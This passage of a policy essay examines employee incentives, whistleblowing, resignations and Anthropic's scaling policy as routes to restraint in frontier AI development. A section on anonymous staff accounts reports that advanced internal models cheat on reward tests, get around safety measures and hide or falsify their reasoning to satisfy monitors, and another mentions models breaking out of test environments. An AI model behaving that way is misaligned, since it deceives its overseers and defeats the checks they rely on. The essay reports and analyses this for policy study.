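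But Murati, who supplied much of the evidence, testified that her concerns were "completely management related" (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). In 2022 she had complained to Altman in writing about constant panic, changing priorities and an instruction to reach $100 million in revenue by any route. Someone could want all of these problems fixed so that OpenAI would build models faster.

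### Whether this was restraint

The directors did not ask anyone to delay a model, stop a training run or spend less on research. Their statement praised Murati's leadership of research and products as well as safety. On the scale of words, procedures, releases and training, the dispute was about procedures, specifically whether the board would get true information and whether safety reviews would happen.

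A board can't hold back a release if it doesn't know what the company is releasing. The dismissal is best understood as the directors' attempt to regain the ability to restrain OpenAI, before they had any particular restraint in mind. According to a Reuters report carried by 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever made the link himself at the trial, where he said Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work).

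On the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, which suggests ambitions beyond removing the chief executive. Sutskever testified that he did not know which side had proposed the merger, that Toner seemed the most supportive, and that he was very unhappy about it. It would have left one fewer company in the race, and in 2019 OpenAI had said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organization for that reason. But the talks ended almost at once over practical obstacles, and they can't explain the dismissal because they began after it.

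The second is Toner's reply to executives who told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. She said it would be consistent. This is a defensible reading of the charter, since OpenAI's stated purpose was to benefit humanity, not to survive. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but thought the answer at that point was "definitely 'No'".

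Even a board willing to see OpenAI collapse might not have slowed the technology much. The directors controlled the organization, but its researchers could have taken their knowledge of how to build its models to Microsoft and resumed work within weeks. Nadella testified that the worst outcome for him was that they would go to Microsoft's competitors, and Murati texted him on the Monday morning about the need not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI.

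### Why the staff took Altman's side

Nobody had asked the staff whether OpenAI should slow down. They heard, without examples, that their chief executive had not been candid, and then watched the company begin to collapse. Sutskever had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Murati might have persuaded some of them, but Toner said she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Murati became the first to sign the letter. Its 747 signatures show how quickly a workforce can turn on directors who threaten its company, but not that everyone who signed opposed restraint.

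Money was one reason staff backed Altman. They were weeks away from a chance to sell shares in a deal led by the investment firm Thrive Capital. Three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information on the Saturday that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. The Information reported that the sale was going ahead again after Altman's return, with investors due to buy up to $1 billion of stock at a valuation of $86 billion. The sums at risk were much larger than the sale. If the $25 billion that Microsoft expected to pay had been split equally among 770 people, each would have received about $32 million. The real distribution was surely very uneven, but even a junior employee could have held shares worth more than years of salary.

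Belief in the mission pushed the signatories the same way. They accused the board of undermining "our mission and company", and many of them probably saw no difference between the two. Someone who thinks OpenAI is the company most likely to build AGI safely will see damage to OpenAI as damage to safety. The same belief makes a job there feel important and gives employees a standing among other researchers that they would lose if the company collapsed.

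Some employees also acted out of loyalty. Microsoft's chief technology officer wrote in an email that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman on the first day to say they would resign. Hundreds posted hearts or the phrase "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online. McCauley testified that she had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning staff about "an evil coup". The 23 employees who had not signed the letter must have felt uncomfortable once most of their colleagues had.

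These motives are hard to separate, even in one person. Brockman once wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that the mission came first but that the money "definitely mattered".

Employee share sales have grown since 2023. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). OpenAI then completed a further sale of about $7 billion for current and former employees, at a valuation of $852 billion, nearly ten times that of 2023, according to 李's *IPO前再套现* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Regular sales may slightly reduce the influence of shares on employees, because those who have already sold some can afford to leave or object. The value of their remaining shares still depends on the company's growth. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, and once those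 shares are trading, news of a delay could move the price the same day.

### An illustrative employee and a six-month delay

Suppose Robin, an engineer at a frontier developer, owns $5 million of its shares, and the company is considering delaying its next model by six months. All the figures are invented. If the company delays alone, rivals take some of its customers and its shares lose 10% of their value. The delay also lowers the chance, from 5% to 4.9%, of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Robin would pay $10,000 to reduce their own risk of death by that much. In the second column, all the leading companies delay together, so the shares lose only 2% and the risk falls by more.

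| | One company delays | All leading companies delay |
|---|---|---|
| Robin's loss on shares | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Cut in the risk to everyone | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of that cut to Robin personally | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Robin's net loss | $490,000 | $50,000 |

A self-interested Robin opposes the delay in both cases, though far less strongly in the second. To break even on a delay by one company, Robin would need it to cut the risk by 5 percentage points, which would eliminate the risk entirely. But if 340 million Americans each valued the safety as much as Robin does, it would be worth $3.4 trillion to them, far more than the $85 billion that shareholders of a company valued at $850 billion would lose.

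Few people are this selfish. Cutting a risk to 8 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 8 million lives on average, so Robin would only have to value each of those lives at about 6 cents to support the delay. Almost anyone who accepted the figures would support it. I suspect that owning shares mainly affects whether an employee accepts the figures in the first place.

 

Robin's shares create a financial incentive to believe that a rival will fill the gap and the delay will achieve nothing. Since that is sometimes true, neither Robin nor anyone else can easily tell whether the belief comes from the evidence or the incentive.

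The example also wrongly treats Robin as the person who decides. One signature among hundreds hardly changes what the company does, so it hardly changes the value of Robin's shares. But it does affect how colleagues and managers treat Robin. This is a reason to give loyalty and social pressure at least as much weight as money in explaining the 2023 letter.

### Insiders who acted against their financial interest

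Money alone does not easily explain Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman. He held about $4 billion in vested shares at the time, which probably made him the largest individual shareholder, and he testified that he was not worried about losing them. He changed his mind within days, and by May 2026 his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation*. But he knew what he owned when he started the process. Money alone does not easily explain Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic either, since he gave up unvested shares by leaving.

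Employees can also weaken the conflict by pledging shares to charity. If Robin had pledged half, the personal loss from a delay by one company would fall from $500,000 to $250,000. But the charity would lose the other $250,000, and a donor who expects that money to save lives may regret that loss just as much. A pledge therefore reduces greed more than it reduces the wish for the company to grow.

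Support for a shared slowdown is better evidence that staff will accept restraint. The OpenAI and Anthropic employees who signed the July 2026 statement called on the United States to control the speed of AI development, according to Wallstreetcn. A national rule would also bind their employers' American rivals, so the signatories are closer to the second column of Robin's table than to the first. Their position is consistent with that of the staff in 2023, who had no assurance that rivals would also be restrained and believed that their own company was about to collapse.

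## Resignations, public warnings and whistleblowing

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in the same week of May 2024, six months after the failed attempt to remove Altman. They had jointly led a team that looked for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote in a post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

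### Shares in exchange for silence

Most people who left OpenAI around that time said far less, and the journalist Kelsey Piper soon reported one reason in Vox. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and not to reveal that they had made the promise. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI also warned that it could exclude them from future share sales. Shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way, so even people who kept their shares might be unable to turn them into cash. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left in April, refused to sign even though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

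Altman apologised. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that carried Altman's signature and gave OpenAI the power to take back vested shares. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms and released them from the promise unless it was mutual.

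If Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the possibility of losing them had been enough to keep people quiet. One former employee's refusal and the documents one reporter obtained then led OpenAI to change its contracts within days. The company conceded little, because former staff could now criticise its plans but the plans stayed the same. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also contained promises not to criticise the company, and told those who had signed them that they were free to raise safety concerns.

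In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former staff of frontier developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter that complained of confidentiality agreements. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The letter asked companies to commit to four things:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
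2. They would give staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organization.
3. They would let current and former staff discuss risks in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding for a company, because each employee would judge when the other channels had failed. A developer that has to protect its models from spies will not want hundreds of people making that judgment separately. The signatories conceded that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first.

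### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts. Suppose testers find that a new model often hides its reasoning, and their company decides to use it anyway to write code for its successor. If no statute forbids this, an employee fired for reporting it to the authorities may have no claim. California's general whistleblower statute, for instance, protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of a law or regulation, so it covers few reports in an industry with few rules.

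In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised the state's governor that whistleblower protections were a key way to make AI companies more transparent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing or contractually silencing covered staff who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. SB 53 also protects staff who report violations of its other rules, such as a developer's duty to follow its own published safety framework. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

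The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming would usually have to rely on the general law. It also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, which excludes disclosures to journalists.

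A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced it in May 2025. It would cover contractors and former staff as well as employees, and would protect reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the failure was legal. The bill went to committee. In September 2026 there was still no federal law regulating AI models, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

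Both texts require the danger to be specific. An employee's belief that the whole industry is moving too fast is an opinion about policy, and no whistleblower statute of this kind would protect them for posting it online. The most widely read warning from an AI company employee so far was of this sort.

### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He spent almost all of that time at OpenAI, then four months at Anthropic, which he considered the more cautious of the two.

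He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not deeply taken in what was at stake for civilization. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers tried to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private.

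Coxon disclosed no secret and accused nobody of a crime, though Axios called him a whistleblower. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that pressure to race might later lead the company to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He thought people there were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this helped them justify pressing on. TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he left because he had concluded that things were speeding up and were not under control, rather than because of any single breakthrough.

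Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, was a little unfair to complain that Coxon failed to say what anyone should do about it. Coxon wrote in one post, quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and in another that a private company should not be the one to launch the final stage of AI development. He also urged researchers at other companies to use the moment to call for different conditions. But he did not say who would impose a ban, how they would enforce it or when it would end.

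Several senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Marks said commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept the companies building, and that researchers' methods could only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account broadly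 accurate.

Hubinger's figure is a personal guess about something that has never happened. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that many serious researchers put the risk far lower, and some at practically zero. His statement about the missing plan is stronger evidence, because he runs the work in question and would know whether a plan existed. Some critics took the posts for fear marketing ahead of a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Investors might like to hear that a product is powerful, but a company selling shares would be unlikely to advertise that it has no way to control what it plans to build.

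*‘Gambling with our lives’*, by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, reports that Anthropic first referred CNN to a later post in which Hubinger said that present models posed little risk of this kind. A spokesperson then said, in a statement quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. The spokesperson added that the industry should adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace at which it releases powerful models. In that statement, the spokesperson did not dispute any of Coxon's claims about what people at Anthropic believed, and announced no change in what the company would train.

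Amodei went further in an essay on pacing development, published on September 12. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, as reported in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). The next day he told CNN, as quoted by paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Paddo thought Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, since he accepted the diagnosis but rejected the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving capabilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. They also disagreed about who should decide. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic would choose its own pace while outside evaluators watched.

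### What the resignation can be shown to have caused

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). By September 13 the first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's. X counts each time it displays a post, so the number of readers was smaller. Coxon had planned for some of the attention by giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, which it published 18 minutes before he posted, but planning can't explain most of the difference. Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on safeguards at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" when he resigned in February 2026, and that post got roughly a million views.

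In a Wired interview described in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, Coxon attributed the attention his post received to timing, because AI models had recently broken out of several companies' test environments. Lichtenberg adds that the public had turned against data centers earlier in the year and was ready to think badly of the industry. He also describes a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, whether or not it is true. If that is what happened, the number of views is not evidence of whether Coxon was right. Paddo credits Hubinger and the others, whose confirmation made one person's claim closer to an admission. Gold and colleagues also reported that the post gained attention after Hubinger's reply. All of these explanations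 fit, and one case isn't enough to distinguish between them.

Hubinger and Marks wrote in response to Coxon. Rozen reported for Reuters that members of Congress also called for new rules that week in response to his concerns, and that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from staff. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked the Speaker of the House for a special session on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, a vocal advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening", according to Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026). In Britain, Darren Jones, a former Treasury minister, called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

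The legislation is harder to credit to Coxon. Cruz pointed to a bill he was writing with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, but Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on it "for quite a while". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said the bill might appear as early as the following week. Coxon may have sped up the bill, but he did not start it. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed banning superintelligence. He also planned a private briefing for senators on September 16, with Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers, but Gold linked this to the recent security incidents, which had been alarming Congress for weeks. Several lawmakers had already written to OpenAI about them.

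Little besides the date links two events at OpenAI on September 9 to Coxon's resignation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher whom some OpenAI directors had considered for the board before the 2023 crisis, joined the board and its safety committee that day. Companies do not usually choose and vet a director overnight. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, also called for national safety rules, but he cited the company's own models and research as the reason. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned the day before Coxon's resignation that the world was unprepared, and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

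Amodei's essay is the most important uncertain case, because it contained plans for Anthropic's own conduct. Four days is a short time to settle such plans and write them up, so he had probably begun before Coxon left. Altman had also said in July that companies might have to pace development. The resignation gave both men a larger audience for views they already held, and may have made those views harder to drop later. Nearly all the effects that can be traced to Coxon with any confidence are on what people said, rather than on procedures, releases or training.

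### Anonymous accounts of unreleased models

Two months later, a much larger group spoke anonymously. On November 24, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Staff were arguing over whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

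The sources described two technical problems. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at collecting the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safety measures. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or falsify that reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a good result on a safety test becomes weaker evidence as models improve. Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were and that they feared profit would decide the matter.

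Neither company denied the account in the replies Mills published. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. The delay is the most interesting claim because it concerns training. But Anthropic did not say how long it lasted, and a company can delay one training run without slowing down over a year.

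The article draws on two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story but makes a poor survey. Some of the people who described the debates worked outside the companies, and the article does not say how many of the rest worked directly with the models. Worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and sources who have talked to each other may be repeating the same few incidents. Readers cannot judge the sources' seniority or motives. The sources also provided no test results for their most serious claim, that internal models had become difficult or even impossible to contain.

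Public evidence supports parts of the account. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so at least one company has models well beyond those it sells. Hubinger and Marks had already said under their own names that nobody knew how to align much more capable systems. The account is therefore good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but weaker evidence about which side was right.

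If AI companies keep their best models to themselves, almost no one but their staff will see them. Journalists would then depend more on anonymous employees, whom SB 53 does not protect when they talk to the press.

### Leaving or staying

*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) suggests that Coxon might have done more good by raising his concerns inside Anthropic, unless the company was ignoring him completely. This objection is weak in his case because he had little influence to give up. He was a junior researcher four months into the job, and he worked on making models more capable. Anthropic lost his help in building stronger models, though it can presumably hire someone else.

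Leike gave up much more than Coxon. He ran a safety team at OpenAI, the company he was criticising, and the team no longer existed after he and Sutskever left. He soon joined Anthropic to do similar work, but OpenAI lost a senior person who could argue for caution in its own meetings. Someone in Leike's position should need a stronger reason to leave than someone in Coxon's. Unfortunately, seniority is also what makes a warning credible. Coxon's was credible only because senior people who were staying vouched for him.

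Hubinger and Marks's support complemented Coxon's departure. Coxon had no Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain from talking up the company, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Hubinger and Marks had the seniority he lacked. His departure or their support alone might have attracted much less notice, as similar statements had before.

Other employees may not be able to speak this freely and keep their jobs. Hubinger's views were close to those of his chief executive, Amodei, whose essay he quoted later that month when he wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe. An employee who publicly contradicted Amodei, or who worked for a company whose leaders played down the danger, would be taking a bigger risk.

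A resignation tends to attract attention only once, because the news is that someone left, and a second person leaving with the same message is less of a story. But people who resign can attract attention again with later work. Kokotajlo has done so with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI development might go, which Coxon told Wired he admired. Coxon said he might produce independent commentary or work for an auditing or transparency agency.

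Resignations also weaken the company's internal debate, but more slowly. If ten worried researchers in a department of forty resign one at a time over a year, each departure gets less coverage than the last, and the worried researchers who remain are increasingly outnumbered. The company also has time to replace those who leave with people who worry less. If all ten leave on the same day, they get one large news story and the company immediately loses a quarter of the department, but nobody is left there to object.

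A collective threat to resign could avoid both problems if the company believed it and gave way. OpenAI's staff made such a threat in 2023 and won within days, but Microsoft had offered them all jobs. Researchers who wanted to slow development would defeat their own purpose by accepting such an offer, and few employers outside frontier AI could hire so many of them.

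## Anthropic's scaling policy and the claim to lead by example

Employees usually object to a company's plans after its leaders have made them, but a company can also write down in advance what it will do if its models become dangerous. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the policy as the first document of its kind. Anthropic meant it to govern its own development and to give other companies something to copy. Carlsmith's hope that companies can promote restraint by setting a good example depends on both.

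### Thresholds, safeguards and the people who decide

In the 2023 version of its scaling policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. More capable models belonged to higher levels, which required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic was about to reach a level before the required safeguards were ready, it had to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

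The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July 2026. For each of the policy's four thresholds, Anthropic separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do itself | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as today's, including filters on dangerous answers and rewards for people who find ways around them | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
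| Replace the scarce experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on early detection | Make the same argument for well-funded teams, which probably requires much better security |
| Sabotage the work of an organization that relies on them heavily | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the systems won't carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
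| Automate AI research, or speed it up dramatically | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish externally reviewed reports | Make a strong argument that neither outsiders, employees nor the models themselves are likely to cause a catastrophe |

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report in which it assesses these dangers and explains why its models' benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models would create much of the danger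 anyway.

At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. These rules give insiders more information than OpenAI's directors said they had in 2023. But before July 2026 all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the full report, and most of them now get a redacted version.

### How the promise to halt changed

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy well before it dropped the promise to halt. After the first year, it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and failed to design the tests in one domain to show the required safety margin. It judged that these lapses had not made its models much less safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), issued that October, allowed six months between rounds of tests instead of three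 and replaced the fixed margin with an informal estimate. In March 2025 the company gave up a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below.

Two months later, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Eight days later, the company applied the level for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The policy did produce real safeguards, including filters on the model's answers, but Anthropic had narrowed the security standard just before it had to meet it.

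Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included the central promise, a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this promise with conditional ones. It now commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

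- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

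Neither condition holds in a close race with even one careless rival. Anthropic added in April that it was still free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic's reason was the collective action problem. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's model, in which one lab's restraint still lowered the risk, did not include that loss.

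Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's scaling policy, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for it for about a year. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

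Critics thought the impression was correct. One, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies, and that the company could have written that condition into the policy if it had meant one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counted the promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among many that Anthropic had abandoned. In a second post on the details, Mowshowitz called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

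GovAI took a middle position, preferring honesty about constraints to promises a company would not keep. That is a reasonable defence of the new text, but it implies that Anthropic probably would not have kept the old promise once doing so became difficult. Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Nobody outside the company can block a change. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but it does not stop them from publishing weaker ones.

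### How the race to the top should work

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, gives the fullest statement of Anthropic's strategy. Amodei describes three ways one careful company could make the whole industry safer. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals who want to hire them have to match those practices. Detailed public analyses of risk also help the rest of society oversee the industry.

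Amodei describes recruitment in the most detail. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has met many recruits and is well placed to notice this. However, he gives no example of a practice that spread this way, and his account supports his own company's strategy.

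An example with invented numbers shows when this mechanism should work. Suppose two companies compete, and if only one has a certain safety practice, it wins recruits and customers worth 3 from the other. If the practice costs 1, the first company gains by adopting it, and its rival then gains by spending 1 to stop losing 3. Neither will want to drop it later. If the practice costs 5, a company concerned only with profit would never adopt it, and one that had adopted it out of conviction could save 5 by dropping it and would lose only 3. Publishing a framework or running more tests is probably cheap enough for the race to the top to work. The promise Anthropic dropped was to halt training, and a long halt is probably too expensive.

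Amodei acknowledges that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead also speeds up the field. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tradeoff for six years, with many mistakes, and has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead. Judging whether the strategy reduces risk would require comparing the safety practices that spread because of Anthropic with the extra speed its competition caused, and nobody has measured either.

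### Which companies followed

The timing is consistent with other companies imitating Anthropic. OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to produce similar documents. Meta published one in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month. Governments had asked for the Seoul promises, however, so Anthropic's example can't fully explain the later frameworks.

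As written, the first version of OpenAI's policy was about as strict as Anthropic's. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated the remaining risk medium or lower, and would develop a model further only if it rated the risk high or lower. Google DeepMind left itself more room by saying that if its safeguards were not ready, it would put work on hold or take other precautions, such as running more precise tests.

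Both companies then made their rules depend more openly on their rivals. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's rewrite came ten months later. GovAI worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but two of the most important had already made theirs conditional. Competition seems to have pushed all three in the same direction, regardless of who moved first.

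There is better evidence that specific precautions spread. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic applied its third safety level, OpenAI applied its own stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent. Like Anthropic, it did so as a precaution, without proof of danger. But OpenAI had written its biological threshold in 2023, and both companies' models were reaching similar abilities, so it might have done the same without Anthropic.

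Outside testing of models that companies use internally has also spread. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess the risks from misaligned agents working inside the companies. Having an outsider ask the same of all four may spread a practice faster than waiting for rivals to notice it in job interviews.

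### Scoring companies against their promises

A published promise is useful only if somebody can check it. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside testers. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

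The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, then Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Amazon and Meta each had 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association that Anthropic helped to found, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The gap could mean that leading companies raise each other's standards, or that companies with better practices are more willing to join.

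The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none scored above two out of three. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, and only the lower figure fits the scores they report for individual companies. Only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats. The companies averaged 34.4% on rewards and other channels for outsiders who report flaws.

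These scores measure documentation more than conduct. A company with excellent but secret security would score zero, and companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. They could not tell which practices would have existed without the promises. The White House never asked anyone to stop training a model, so a company could have scored 100% while developing AI as fast as it could.

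### Claude Mythos Preview

In its best-known act of restraint under the new policy, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organizations to find and fix flaws in their own software. On June 9 it launched for general use Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

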